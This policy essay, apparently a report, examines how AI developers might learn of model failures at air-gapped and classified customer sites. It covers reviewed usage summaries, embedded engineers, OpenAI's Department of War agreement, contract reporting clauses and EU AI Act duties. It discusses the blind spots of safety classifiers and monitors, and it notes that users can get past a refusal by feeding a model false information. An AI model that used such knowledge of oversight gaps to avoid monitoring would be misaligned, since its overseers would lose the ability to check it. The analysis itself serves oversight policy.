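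An air-gapped site has no connection for uploads or secure aggregation, but it could run the summary program inside. Staff would then review the result and carry it out on a disk, as GitLab's offline customers can do with their usage reports. They could also send it over a one-way link, hardware that passes data in only one direction. An outgoing link keeps intruders out, but a secret service worries at least as much about leaks, so somebody would still have to read the report before it was sent.

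An advantage of this slow method over the automatic ones is that the report can describe a single failure. If a person approves every line, the report needs no noise or minimum group size. The office could write that the model left a court order out of a 300-page file, that most of the pages were scans, and that the order was near the end. An engineer could build a test from those three facts.

In 2026 Anthropic let research groups at Stanford and Oxford and the evaluation organisation METR each study about 250,000 conversations with Claude that they were not allowed to read. The researchers wrote the questions, Anthropic ran them on its own servers, and its staff reviewed each description of a group of conversations before releasing it. If a ministry exported summaries in a similar way, it would take Anthropic's role and the developer would take the researchers' role.

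The pilot shows that the results depend heavily on who writes the questions. Anthropic had the researchers test their questions on WildChat, a public collection of conversations, where they could check the answers against the text. Some questions that worked there produced misleading categories on real Claude traffic, and the errors were hard to catch because nobody could read the conversations. Anthropic removed the results for one of Oxford's questions because it suspected that the wording had misled the model. A developer that wrote categories for a ministry would make the same kind of mistake, probably more often, because it knows less about the ministry's work than Anthropic knows about Claude users.

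The ministry could write the categories itself, but it might ask only about what annoys its own staff. It would be better for the developer to draft them and for the ministry to test them on a few hundred of its own logs, where cleared staff can compare the model's answers with the text. Anthropic also found that a model asked to name a problem in every conversation will name one even when there is none. The model therefore needs the option to answer "nothing notable", or the report will greatly exaggerate the number of faults. A member of staff would have to read the conversations labelled "other" to find faults that fit no category.

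Someone at the site also has to approve the release of the summary. A security officer can judge whether a sentence reveals an operation, and a privacy officer can judge whether it identifies a family. A manager may want to delete something only because it makes their department look bad. Anthropic's agreements with the researchers limited its review to user privacy, information that would help people break its rules, its own confidential information and the accuracy of the research. It removed or redacted between 1.8 and 3.3 per cent of the groups in each study, and told the researchers each time that it had done so and why. A ministry could do the same, although the reason would sometimes be secret.

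Review takes time, and Anthropic describes the pilot as slow and resource-intensive. The partnerships began in February 2026 and the first results came out in August. If a ministry took six months to clear a report, hosted customers might have stopped using the version of the model it described by the time the developer received it.

A false summary would be hard to notice from outside. The site would probably examine the logs with the model it already has, so the summary would share that model's blind spots. Anthropic's labels also exaggerate some problems, since Claude tends to describe minor issues in severe terms. Two runs on the same data produce different groups, so the developer could mistake a random change between two monthly reports for a trend.

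The customer's staff can catch some of these errors by comparing a random sample of conversations with the report, much as Anthropic's staff did when they tested Clio. They could also add 50 invented case files to the logs, each with a known omission in its summary, and see how many the program counts. If it counts only 20, the developer knows to treat the reported figure for real cases as much too low. Protected hardware could produce a signed record that the agreed program ran, but this would not show that staff had given the program all the logs or that nobody had edited the report afterwards. A developer that suspected deliberate falsification would need to send an inspector, and the customer would have to agree to let them in.

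None of the published systems has produced a reviewed summary of how people used an AI model on an air-gapped network, though an agency that produced one for the model's developer might well keep it secret. Each system has done part of what that would require. Anthropic has released reviewed summaries of AI use, but they covered use on its own servers. Google has analysed data that its staff cannot read, but phones have to upload it first. GitLab accepts files that people carry out of offline sites, but those files contain counts and settings. The monitor in Claude Gov already produces prompt scores that could go into a summary, though Anthropic cannot read the scores.

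## Can vendor staff at sensitive sites carry the lessons back?

A reviewed summary leaves a closed network only if someone inside writes it and gets it approved, and the customer's staff have other work to do. A vendor could assign this task to a forward-deployed engineer, one of its own engineers who works inside the customer's organisation. Exponent's *What Is a Forward Deployed Engineer?* (2026), a careers guide, describes the job as half engineering and half consultancy, in which the engineer works out what the customer needs, builds it and gets it running on the customer's systems.

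Palantir claims in a job advertisement to have pioneered the role. The software company Oxagile traces it to Palantir's work for intelligence agencies in the early 2000s. The agencies held sensitive data and could not explain clearly what they needed, so Palantir's engineers sat with agency staff and watched them work. This also shortened the route for complaints, which normally pass through several people and get filtered before reaching anyone who can fix the problem.

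AI companies have taken up the idea quickly. Exponent cites Indeed figures showing that job postings for the role rose from 643 in April 2025 to 5,330 a year later. Fortune (2026) reported that Microsoft, Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were all hiring for it in September 2026. These engineers connect AI products to a customer's existing systems, create new workflows and teach the customer's own engineers, according to the newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer (2025). Their main task is to make the product work for the customer, so what they learn about safety is usually a by-product.

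### What an engineer on site can notice

Logs record what people ask a model and what it answers, but not what they do before and after. Suppose an analyst finds that the model misses details in the middle of long reports, so she pastes each report in three parts. The log shows three short requests, all apparently successful. An engineer at the next desk would probably ask why she was splitting up the reports.

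Misplaced trust is even harder to find in a log. If an officer copies an answer into a briefing without opening the source, the log looks the same as if he had checked every line. In its July 2026 principles for national security work, OpenAI acknowledges that people who review a model's output may defer to it, or may not have time to assess it. Someone has to watch the reviewers at a particular headquarters to find out whether this happens there.

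Staff may also quietly stop using the model for a task it does badly. Usage counts would fall, but they would also fall in a month with less of that work. An engineer who knows the staff can ask them why they used the model less.

She would also miss things that logs record, such as how the night shift uses the model, and anyone misusing it would wait until she had gone home. She would learn most if the customer also let her use the logs, for example to check how many other analysts were splitting their reports.

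### OpenAI's claims and the contract

The main public example of developer staff working alongside a model on classified networks is OpenAI's agreement with the US Department of War, reached on 27 February 2026. OpenAI described the agreement publicly the next day and announced additional language on domestic surveillance on 2 March. Just before the deal, an unnamed source told Axios that OpenAI wanted to keep strengthening its monitoring as it learned from real use, and to have researchers with security clearances track how the Department used the technology (*Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight*, 2026). This would amount to iterative deployment inside a classified network.

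According to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), the models run only in the cloud, not on devices such as drones, and OpenAI has full discretion over the "safety stack", the set of safeguards it runs. OpenAI claims that this arrangement, including classifiers it runs and updates, will let it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. Cleared engineers will help the government, and cleared safety and alignment researchers will be "in the loop".

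The contract clauses that OpenAI published with these claims cover only how the Department may use the models, not classifiers, verification or staff. More of the contract became public in September after a freedom-of-information lawsuit. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes an amendment dated 27 February under which OpenAI engineers will work within the military, possibly at combatant commands, the headquarters that direct operations. The government completely redacted the amendment's section on "System Oversight".

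| OpenAI's claim | Support in the public contract text | What remains undisclosed |
|---|---|---|
| The models run only in the cloud | None in the clauses OpenAI published | What OpenAI staff outside the classified network can see |
| OpenAI controls the safety stack | None in those clauses; the oversight section is redacted | What the safeguards are, and whether they can block a request |
| OpenAI can verify its red lines independently | None in those clauses; the oversight section is redacted | Who reads the classifier results, and what follows a flag |
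| Cleared engineers help the government | The amendment provides for embedded engineers | How many there are, and what they may report to OpenAI |
| Cleared safety researchers are involved | None in the clauses OpenAI published | Whether they work on site, and what the Department shows them |
| The red lines are in the contract | Clauses restrict surveillance, autonomous weapons and high-stakes decisions, partly by reference to existing law | How OpenAI would establish a breach |

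Independent verification would be the most useful of these for learning from use. The public text does not support it, though the redacted section may. But classifier results on a classified network are probably classified too, so at best a few cleared OpenAI employees could read them. The verification would not be very independent if the Department decided which results those employees saw.

OpenAI also described the safeguards before the two sides had settled them. On 4 March, Connie LaRossa, who leads the company's US national security policy, said their terms "are still being negotiated", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO attacks OpenAI's Pentagon deal as "safety theater"*. Open questions, including the technical safeguards, were meant to be resolved during a three-month implementation period.

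By early November, neither side appeared to have published an account of how the safeguards had worked, how many requests the classifiers had flagged or what the engineers had learned. The Department approved an OpenAI product in August after months of security testing, but only for unclassified work (Tucker, 2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*).

OpenAI's public position has meanwhile become more modest. Its July principles apply to its existing work for the Department, according to OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026). In the principles, OpenAI accepts that its visibility "may appropriately be limited" in highly sensitive environments. It also says that it is not the right institution to oversee how governments use AI, and that government officials should do so, with the help of audit logs and misuse classifiers where the risk warrants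 them. OpenAI does not say whether the Department's classified networks are among the environments where its visibility may be limited.

### What a classifier cannot know

In the leaked memo to his staff, Anthropic's Dario Amodei estimated that safeguards like those in the agreement were "maybe 20% real and 80% safety theater" in military use. He argued that a model lacks information about whether a person will review its answer, whether the data it is analysing concerns Americans, or whether the customer obtained that data properly. Users can often get around a refusal by giving the model false information about the data.

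Amodei gave no basis for the percentages that The Decoder reports, and he apparently wrote the memo within hours of a rival's deal being announced. Fortune (2026) reported that he later apologised for the memo. He also discussed a classifier that Palantir had offered to both companies, although OpenAI is reportedly not working with Palantir for the Department. His reasons still apply to any classifier that sees only text.

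The contract's wording makes the problem harder, because the language added on 2 March prohibits "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance. In The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* (2026), a former Pentagon official said that such language would let the Department do much as it liked and then claim that it had not meant to. A classifier could flag a search through Americans' location records, but it could not establish the intent of the official who ran it.

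OpenAI argues that its safeguards work together, and that other developers have relied mainly on usage policies. The comparison has some merit, since Anthropic cannot read even the risk scores that Claude Gov's monitor records. Amodei's objections also give a good reason to have people on site. An engineer who connected a database to the model would probably know where the data came from. If she worked at a headquarters, she might also see whether officers checked the model's answers before acting on them.

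But she might not be allowed to tell her employer what she learns. When Bloomberg News asked Amodei whether the US military had used Anthropic's tools in an airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he said he did not know, according to The Intercept. An OpenAI engineer at the right headquarters might know the answer to a similar question about her company's model but not be allowed to tell Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive.

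Some agencies may be outside the agreement. OpenAI says the Department affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, will not use the service without a new agreement. Fortune (2026) reported that the company's head of national security partnerships told a colleague the contract does not cover intelligence agencies' work under Title 50, the part of US law that generally governs covert action and covert intelligence gathering. Brad Carson, a former under secretary of the Army who co-founded a political group partly funded by Anthropic, told The Intercept that he doubted the NSA exclusion was in the contract. If the exclusion holds, OpenAI's engineers will not learn how a model performs in those agencies' work.

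### How one lesson gets out

Suppose an engineer works at a military headquarters where analysts use a model to combine daily reports on fuel stocks. Sometimes a report corrects an earlier one that it identifies only by serial number, and the model keeps the old figure. The analysts have noticed this and now check the last few reports by hand. The engineer sees them checking and asks why.

She now has everything a developer could want: the reports, the prompt, the wrong total and an explanation from someone who knows the work. She can repeat the request and watch the model fail again.

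She cannot take any of this out of the building. The places and quantities are secret, and this headquarters' use of a model to plan its fuel supplies may be secret too. She therefore writes that the model ignores corrections that identify an earlier report only by its serial number. Her colleagues outside will have no example to test. They also won't know how often the fault occurs or that it nearly left a squadron without fuel, so they may not treat it as urgent.

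A reviewer then has to clear her description. He may worry that the remark about serial numbers reveals how the military organises its reports. He would be blamed for a leak but probably not for removing a useful detail, so he approves a vaguer sentence that leaves out the cause of the fault: "The model sometimes uses outdated figures when summarising several documents."

Her uncleared colleagues write some invented reports containing corrections. The model handles these well because each correction repeats the name of the place. They might then give up, or they might find and fix a different fault that also fits the sentence, with no way to tell that it isn't the one the engineer saw. She can test the new version on the original reports when it reaches the headquarters, but if it fails she has to repeat the process.

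A good engineer can avoid much of this loss. While still on site, she could write a set of invented reports about flour deliveries to a chain of bakeries, with the same kind of corrections, and confirm that the model makes the same mistake. The reviewer would then need to clear only the invented reports, though he might still object to the numbering. If he approved them, her colleagues could reproduce the fault within minutes.

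Cleared researchers could also help by studying the original reports inside the network, where they might find the cause without sending anything out. But to correct the fault in the models it trains for everyone else, OpenAI would still need some description of the fault from inside the network.

The contracts that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI signed in 2025 also offer a more formal route. According to The Intercept, the Department may give the companies sets of test questions based on military uses, along with briefings on its missions, in the stated hope of allowing "iterative refinement" of the models. Test questions that uncleared staff could use would be much more helpful than a vague sentence, but permission to share them doesn't show that the Department has done so. Like other prepared tests, the questions might also miss a problem that analysts had learned to work around.

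### Few engineers, with other duties

*OpenAI Reaches Classified AI Deployment Deal With DOW* (Smith, 2026) reports that more than a million people used the Department's unclassified AI platform in its first two months. There is no comparable public figure for OpenAI's models on classified networks. If 50 engineers each watched 20 tasks a day, the group would see a fault that affected one task in 1,000 about once a day. But each engineer would see it only about once every ten weeks, and might dismiss it as a fluke unless she could compare notes with the others. Engineers at different secret sites might need permission to do that.

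The Intercept objected in March that OpenAI had not explained how its experts could oversee an organisation with more than 2 million service members and nearly 800,000 civilian staff. This is a strong objection to the claim that engineers can verify the red lines, because a breach could happen in an office they never visit. It matters less for common faults, which a few engineers in busy offices could find.

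The engineers also depend on the customer's goodwill. The Department presumably decides which rooms they may enter and whom they may question, and it has treated an Anthropic executive's questions about a military operation as evidence that the company was a security threat. The War Department says it has agreements with eight companies to put AI on its classified networks, so it can also turn to other suppliers.

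Reporting misuse would be much harder than reporting a fault in the model. If the fuel analysts were instead searching purchased records of Americans' locations, the engineer would have to accuse the people she worked with. A former Pentagon official asked in The Intercept whether even a one-star general could raise such a problem without the defence secretary moving him to another post. Altman reportedly told OpenAI's staff that the secretary, Pete Hegseth, would have ultimate authority over how the Department used the contract. OpenAI says it could terminate the agreement if the government broke the terms, but it would first have to learn of the breach.

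An embedded engineer also has commercial duties. Under the amendment, she is there to help officials use OpenAI's system, and OpenAI wants more government work. In November it hired Dan Driscoll, who had resigned as Army secretary two months earlier. *OpenAI’s hiring of former Army Secretary just 2 months after Pentagon resignation* (Rogelberg, 2026) quotes Gwanhoo Lee, a professor at American University, who sees the hire as part of an effort to strengthen the company's business with government agencies.

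Commercial and safety interests often coincide, because an engineer who wants the customer to renew also wants to fix the fuel totals. They diverge when the customer likes something that the developer ought to worry about. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, found a request for "minimal refusal rates" in one of the released contract papers. OpenAI says the paper was an early draft and that it rejected the wording. A government lawyer confirmed that the paper was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. Whichever version is right, OpenAI's engineers will probably hear much more about refusals than about officers who trust the model too readily.

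Security clearances limit whom the developer can send. The person who best understands a fault may not have a clearance, and many AI researchers cannot easily get a US one because they are not US citizens. Clearing people in advance costs money and requires guessing which specialists will be needed. A cleared engineer who moves from one headquarters to another can at least look for the serial-number fault there without taking a document out of the first. If she leaves the company before anyone approves a description of the fault, her uncleared colleagues may never hear about it.

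## What do licences and contracts oblige customers to report?

Licences and contracts for AI models already contain many reporting duties, but most concern stolen models or leaked data, and those in government contracts usually require the vendor to report to the customer. A contract can also require the customer to report faults. An engineer who finds a fault inside a closed network needs permission to describe it outside, and the contract can grant that permission in advance.

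### What open-weight licences ask for

The *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* requires users to follow Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy*. In that policy, Meta asks them to "please report" violations, software bugs and other problems that could lead to a violation. Users can report issues with the model on GitHub, risky content through a form, security bugs through a web page, and violations or unlicensed use by email.

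The word "Please" makes this an invitation. A lawyer could argue that reporting is compulsory because the licence requires users to follow the whole policy, but it would be harsh to revoke a licence over an ignored request. Even a duty to report wouldn't cover many faults, such as a summary that leaves out a court order, because they don't lead anyone to break Meta's rules. The social services office could still report the omission voluntarily, but because the GitHub page is public, the office would have to leave out all case details.

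Meta's *Acceptable Use Policy* for Llama 3 requires users to tell their own end users about "any known dangers" of their AI system. If a hospital learned that its model misread dosages, it would have to warn its doctors but would not have to tell Meta. The Llama 4 licence requires anyone who distributes copies to keep an attribution notice, and some models built with Llama must have names that begin with "Llama". These rules make modified versions easier to find once someone has published them.

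Neither the licence nor the usage policy for OpenAI's two open-weight models mentions reporting. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says the models come under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence, and a usage policy. A change to the policy file (*Update the model name in USAGE_POLICY*, by dkundel-openai and Enes) shows that the policy has only two sentences, one setting out OpenAI's aims and the other committing users to obey the law. VentureBeat's *OpenAI returns to open source roots with new models gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b* notes that a number of Chinese open models used the same licence.

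OpenAI developed the gpt-oss models with feedback from the open-source community. It doesn't offer them through its API or in ChatGPT, so it has no hosted traffic of its own from them. After release, it therefore depends more than it does with its other models on what users, researchers and hosting companies choose to tell it.

### Google's duty to report a stolen model

Google Cloud's air-gapped terms require customers to promptly report unauthorised access to a model, as well as the loss, destruction or alteration of any model on their machines. Customers must then limit the harm and cooperate with Google's investigation. The main agreement's "Reporting Verification" provisions apply to the duty to report, and Google can immediately suspend a customer for breaking the security rules.

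Google's terms therefore already contain most of what a working reporting duty needs: a defined event, a deadline, follow-up, a means of checking and a penalty. They have no equivalent for harmful answers, probably because Google has less incentive to write one, not because it would be hard to draft. A stolen model is a direct loss to Google, while a bad summary mainly hurts the customer and the people described in the file.

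Customers who operate Google's software themselves must also report any unauthorised use they become aware of. This might include an official searching case files for information about his former wife. The requirement doesn't apply to Gemini, which Google supplies only as a service.

The same terms contain a condition that might produce more reports than a duty to report would. Google promises that its software will work as documented for a year, and will repair, replace or refund it if it doesn't. A customer loses that protection unless it tells Google within 30 days of discovering a fault, so it has an incentive to report the fault promptly. But this warranty doesn't cover Gemini either.

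GitLab's requirement that most paying customers send it operational counts is also a reporting duty, but such counts would not reveal any bad answers.

### Government contracts make the vendor report

In 2026 the US General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing for much of the federal government, introduced a contract clause for large language models. It published drafts in March and June, issued the final version on 28 September and put it into effect on 19 October. The clause applies when an agency buys a system that takes in or produces government data and has a language model as a material feature.

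The Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) lists the notices that a contractor must give the government. The contractor must report an incident affecting government data within 72 hours of discovering it, send daily updates until the incident is over, and preserve the evidence for 90 days. It must also report a material violation of the clause within 72 hours of learning of it, and give 30 days' warning before a material change such as replacing the model. An older defence rule on cyber incidents, DFARS 252.204-7012, likewise gave contractors 72 hours to report to the Department of Defense.

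This makes sense for a hosted service, where the vendor often learns of an incident first. The Legal 500 advises contractors to set up escalation procedures because information about an incident "may first reside with a third-party provider". With a self-hosted model, the agency's own staff will usually know first, and these notices don't require them to tell anyone.

The incidents in question are security incidents, which MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* describes as those that may affect the confidentiality, integrity or availability of government data. When a model leaves a court order out of a summary, the case file itself is still confidential, unaltered and available. A lawyer might argue that the faulty summary is also government data and lacks integrity, but security staff normally use "integrity" to mean that data has not been changed without authorisation.

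GSA's March draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have required contractors to set up a channel through which agencies could report concerns "without requiring incident classification". A caseworker could then have reported a bad summary without deciding whether it counted as an incident. But agencies would not have had to use the channel, even if an official noticed that answers had become less truthful. Contractors would have had seven days to disclose a change that caused such a decline.

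The March draft also limited what a contractor could do with a report. It prohibited using government data to train or otherwise improve a model. Government data included everything an agency submitted to the system and nearly everything the system produced. If an official had invented a case file to reproduce the missing court order and run it through the model, the invented file would have become government data. The contractor could have used it to support that agency, but not to improve the model for others.

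GSA has since narrowed the definition in its final clause, which does not count metadata and logs as system outputs, according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026). The clause still prohibits the developer from training on government data unless the contract expressly authorises it.

The June draft came closest to imposing a duty on the customer. According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), the duty would have applied if an agency found that a model had broken the government's "unbiased AI principles", which included being truthful and admitting uncertainty. The agency would then have had to disclose enough, in confidence, for the contractor to understand the finding and correct the problem. An agency that noticed errors but tolerated them would not have had to report them. The final clause replaced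 the principles with a requirement that the contractor make reasonable efforts to prioritise accuracy and objectivity, so the finding that would have triggered the agency's duty no longer exists in that form.

Even a contractor that hears about a fault might not tell the developer. The final clause defines a subcontractor as a supplier that handles government data, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). The developer of an open-weight model that the contractor downloaded handles no such data, so it is not a subcontractor, and it may not know that the government uses its model. The June draft would have imposed duties on developers themselves. PSC (2026), a trade association for government contractors, called those duties "unworkable" for open-weight developers, and GSA dropped the definition of a developer. GSA plans another round of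 public comment before it makes the clause a permanent rule, so developers could still ask for contractors to be required to report faults to them.

The clauses OpenAI has published from its agreement with the Department of War do not require the Department to report failures. OpenAI expects to join a working group of AI companies, cloud providers and officials, including some from the Department's operational side. Members could share lessons there if they choose to.

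| Text | What someone has to report | Who tells whom | Status | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 use policy (Meta) | Violations, bugs and problems that could lead to a violation | User to Meta | Invitation | None |
| Llama 3 use policy (Meta) | Known dangers of an AI system | User to its own end users | Duty | None |
| gpt-oss policy (dkundel-openai and Enes) | Nothing | – | – | – |
| Air-gapped terms (Google Cloud) | A leaked, lost or altered model | Customer to Google | Duty | Promptly |
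| Air-gapped software warranty (Google Cloud) | Software that does not work as documented | Customer to Google | Condition of a repair or refund | 30 days from discovery |
| March draft (GSA) | Performance problems and concerns | Agency to contractor | Optional | None |
| Final GSA clause (The Legal 500) | Incidents affecting government data | Contractor to government | Duty | 72 hours from discovery |

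None of these texts requires customers to report a bad answer to the developer. Some private contracts may, but companies rarely publish the terms they negotiate, and the government redacted the oversight section of OpenAI's amendment.

### A clause that could work

The invented clause below shows what such a duty might look like. It assumes that the developer sells directly to the customer. If the customer bought through a reseller, the reseller's contracts with both parties would have to require it to pass reports on.

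> (1) The customer will report any wrong answer or unrequested action by the model that seriously harms someone, or would have done so if nobody had caught it, and any serious misuse by someone with access to the model. (2) The customer will name a contact, who will send the developer what he or she knows within five working days of hearing of an event. A fuller report will follow within 30 days. (3) The report will give the model's version, any changes the customer has made to it, the kind of task, what went wrong, what harm followed and how often staff have seen the problem. It will contain no personal or secret data. Where possible, it will include an invented example that causes the same fault. (4) The customer may send the report despite any confidentiality term in this contract. The developer may use it to test and train its models and to warn others, without naming the customer, but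 may not use it for sales. (5) The developer will not sue the customer, suspend its service or raise its price because of a report. It may still act on evidence from elsewhere. (6) Every three months, the customer will state how many reports it has sent and how many it has withheld, even if both numbers are zero. Once a year, an auditor whom both sides accept may compare the reports with the customer's internal complaints. (7) If the law forbids the customer to send part of a report, the customer will send the rest.

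The definition in the first paragraph is the hardest part to get right. If customers had to report every wrong answer, a busy office might have to file several reports a day and would soon ignore the rule. Limiting reports to injuries would leave the developer unaware of near misses that could have warned it. Customers could still disagree about what "seriously" means, so the developer would need to supply examples.

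The deadline for reporting a faulty model can be longer than the GSA's 72 hours, which is suited to break-ins, where the intruder may still have access. A faulty model doesn't get worse while the contact writes a report, though other customers may be running the same version. The first report can be incomplete, because a full explanation could take weeks. The March draft also allowed incomplete first reports for security incidents.

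### Testing the clause on three events

Suppose a hospital's model omits a penicillin allergy from its summary of a patient's records. A nurse remembers the allergy and stops the prescription. The clause's first paragraph covers the event even though nobody was hurt. If the nurse tells the contact, the developer could learn within a week that the model missed an allergy recorded on a scanned page, and could test the model on an invented patient record with the same fault. The clause works well here if somebody notices the error and the contact is easy to reach.

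It also shows why the protection in the fifth paragraph has to be broad. Google's terms prohibit clinical use of its generative AI, so a hospital that reported this event to Google would be admitting that it had broken them. If the protection excluded customers who break the rules, the hospital would have good reason not to report the event. The example clause protects what the customer reports but leaves the developer free to act on what it learns elsewhere. It cannot protect the hospital from a patient, who isn't a party to the contract and might use the report in court.

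The clause works less well when the social services official uses the model to search for his former wife, because it depends on a manager catching him. The manager can report the misuse without naming him, and the developer would learn that its model had helped someone work out where a woman was by combining information from several files. It could then train the model to question such requests, or give customers a tool that flags them. But if the office's leaders had ordered the searches, they would have to report their own misuse.

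The clause is weakest on a classified network. At the military headquarters where the model ignored corrections to fuel reports, the contract would permit the contact to describe the fault, but it can't override secrecy law. A security officer would still have to approve every sentence, and might not even let the headquarters say how many reports it had withheld.

The clause could still save some time, because the security officer would have an agreed list of what a report should contain and could clear the invented reports about flour deliveries that reproduced the same fault. The fourth paragraph would also let the developer train on those reports. If the headquarters had bought the model through a GSA contract, the GSA clause would otherwise prohibit that training.

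### Why a developer could rarely enforce it

When a customer reports no failures, the developer can't tell whether there were none or the customer hid them, unless it can observe failures itself. If it could, it would have little need for a clause requiring the customer to report them.

An unusually low number of reports could sometimes suggest that a customer is under-reporting. Suppose similar customers report one serious fault in every 100,000 tasks, and one customer has run 500,000 tasks without reporting any. The developer would have expected about five reports. If faults occur independently, the chance of none is *e*^−5, or less than 1 per cent. With only 50,000 tasks, the chance would be 61 per cent, so the method works only for heavy users. The developer also needs to know how many tasks the customer ran, which an invoice might show roughly. Because the customer's tasks may be easier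 than other customers', a low count would justify asking the customer about it but not taking legal action.

Even if the developer could prove a breach, it would have no good way to penalise the customer. If it ended the contract, it would lose a paying customer and any future reports, and a hospital might lose a tool that works well most of the time. To claim damages, the developer would have to show what it had lost by not hearing about one bad summary. Google can suspend a customer that is careless with its models because a leak could cost Google far more than the contract is worth. A developer would rarely lose that much because a summary in a customer's hospital left out an allergy.

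A customer that must report only the violations it knows of has a reason not to look for them. GSA's 72-hour deadline for reporting a violation starts only when the contractor actually knows of it. This is fair, since nobody can report what they don't know, but a customer could avoid the duty by never checking the model's answers. A stronger clause would require the customer to check a random sample of the answers, which would cost more to comply with.

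Enforcement is even harder with open weights, because the developer may not know who the user is. Meta couldn't enforce its ban on military use against the ChatBIT researchers, and it couldn't have enforced a reporting duty either. A developer could add such a duty to its licence, but companies that wanted to avoid it could choose a model under Apache 2.0 instead.

### What clauses can do anyway

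Many customers would follow a reporting clause without any threat, because their staff generally do what the organisation has agreed to. The clause means that someone at the office is responsible for receiving a caseworker's complaint, knows whom to send it to and has a list of what to include. Meta's four reporting channels provide part of this without requiring customers to report. Inviting reports and giving a working address may well produce more of them than a strict obligation that provides no address.

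The permission to report is probably the most useful part of the clause. A cautious official who is unsure whether she may discuss a fault with a supplier will usually say nothing, and her lawyer will probably support that. If the contract already allows reports that contain no personal or secret data, she only has to show that hers contains none. The permission helps even if the customer never accepts the duty to report, so a developer that can't get the whole clause could ask for only the second, third and fourth paragraphs.

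Audit rights could help to catch concealment, but they usually belong to the customer. The Dutch government won the right to audit Microsoft, and the March draft would have let US agencies test a contractor's model whenever they liked. An auditor acting for the developer would want to compare staff complaints about the model with the reports the customer had sent, and ask why some complaints had not been reported. A bank might let an outside firm do this. An intelligence service almost certainly would not, but its own inspectors could make the comparison and send the developer a signed statement, though the developer would then be relying on part of the organisation it was trying to check.

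A developer could also pay for reports, preferably by giving a discount to any customer that names a contact, sends its quarterly figures on time and checks a few thousand random tasks a year, regardless of what it finds. Paying for each fault would bring in a lot of trivial reports, and giving a discount to customers that report few faults would reward them for staying silent.

A warranty like Google's would give customers an incentive to report faults without a discount. A developer could promise to investigate any serious fault that a customer reports within 30 days with an example that reproduces it, and to refund part of the fee if it can't fix the fault. Developers seem unwilling to take on a cost that they can't easily predict, since their current terms warn that answers may be wrong.

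## Do AI laws require incidents to reach the developer?

A customer that refuses to sign a reporting clause may still be legally required to report incidents. From December 2027, the EU's AI Act will require organisations that use certain AI systems to report serious incidents to the company that sells the system, wherever those systems run. That company often did not train the model inside the system. California and New York require the model's developer to report incidents, but only once it learns of them.

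### What European customers will have to report

Many of the AI Act's duties concern "high-risk" systems, such as tools for hiring or for deciding who gets credit. The Act divides these duties between the customer and the provider, which puts the system on the market under its own name. In an example from the European Commission, a bank uses a CV-screening tool, and the provider is the company that developed the tool.

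The European Commission's *Article 26* requires a customer that identifies a serious incident to immediately inform the provider, and then the importer or distributor and the national market surveillance authority. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* (2024) explains that they also include breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, so unlawful discrimination can count.

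The duty to tell the provider doesn't depend on who hosts the system, so it applies to a hospital with an air-gapped system just as it does to one using a cloud service. Customers must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months if they control them, so a self-hosting customer should have records to investigate.

If a nurse notices that a high-risk system has missed an allergy and stops the prescription in time, no serious incident has occurred. The hospital would still have to inform the provider and the authority if it had reason to think that the system endangers patients in normal use. But it would then also have to stop using the system, so a hospital that relies on it has a strong reason to treat the missed allergy as a one-off.

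The provider also has to report to the authority. The European Commission's *Article 73* gives it 15 days, 10 if someone has died, or two if the incident disrupts critical infrastructure or is a widespread infringement. The period starts when the provider or, "where applicable", the customer becomes aware of the incident. The provider then has to investigate and take corrective action. These reports are mainly for regulators. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes an early warning system for market surveillance authorities.

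The European Commission's *Article 72* also requires providers to actively collect data on how their systems perform throughout their lifetime. According to the Commission's *Recital 155*, this should let providers use experience to improve their systems, which is much the same case OpenAI makes for iterative deployment. But Article 72 gives providers no right to customers' data. It refers only to data that customers "may" provide, and Article 26 requires customers to inform the provider "where relevant". Police forces can withhold sensitive operational data.

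These requirements might not apply to the social services office at all. A system that assesses whether people qualify for public benefits is high-risk, but a general assistant that summarizes files for a caseworker may not be.

### Most of these duties have not started

The customer's duties were to begin in August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They now begin on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

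ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* does not list the provider's duties to collect data and report incidents among the postponed provisions, so the duties have formally applied since 2 August 2026. In practice, they probably apply to few systems yet, because the Omnibus postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk.

Older systems get a further exemption. If a provider has lawfully sold even one unit of a system before the relevant date, it can keep selling the same type and model without the new duties, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. A customer could therefore install a hiring tool from 2026 in 2029, and no reporting duties would apply to it. The exemption also gives the provider a reason to avoid a major redesign, even one that would fix a fault.

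### The model inside the system

Many providers build their systems on another company's model. In these cases, the AI Act mostly requires the model's developer to help the provider. Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, the two companies must agree in writing what information, technical access and help the developer will give. Free and open-source tools are exempt from this rule, but general-purpose models are not, even when their weights are open. The article does not require the provider to tell the developer about incidents.

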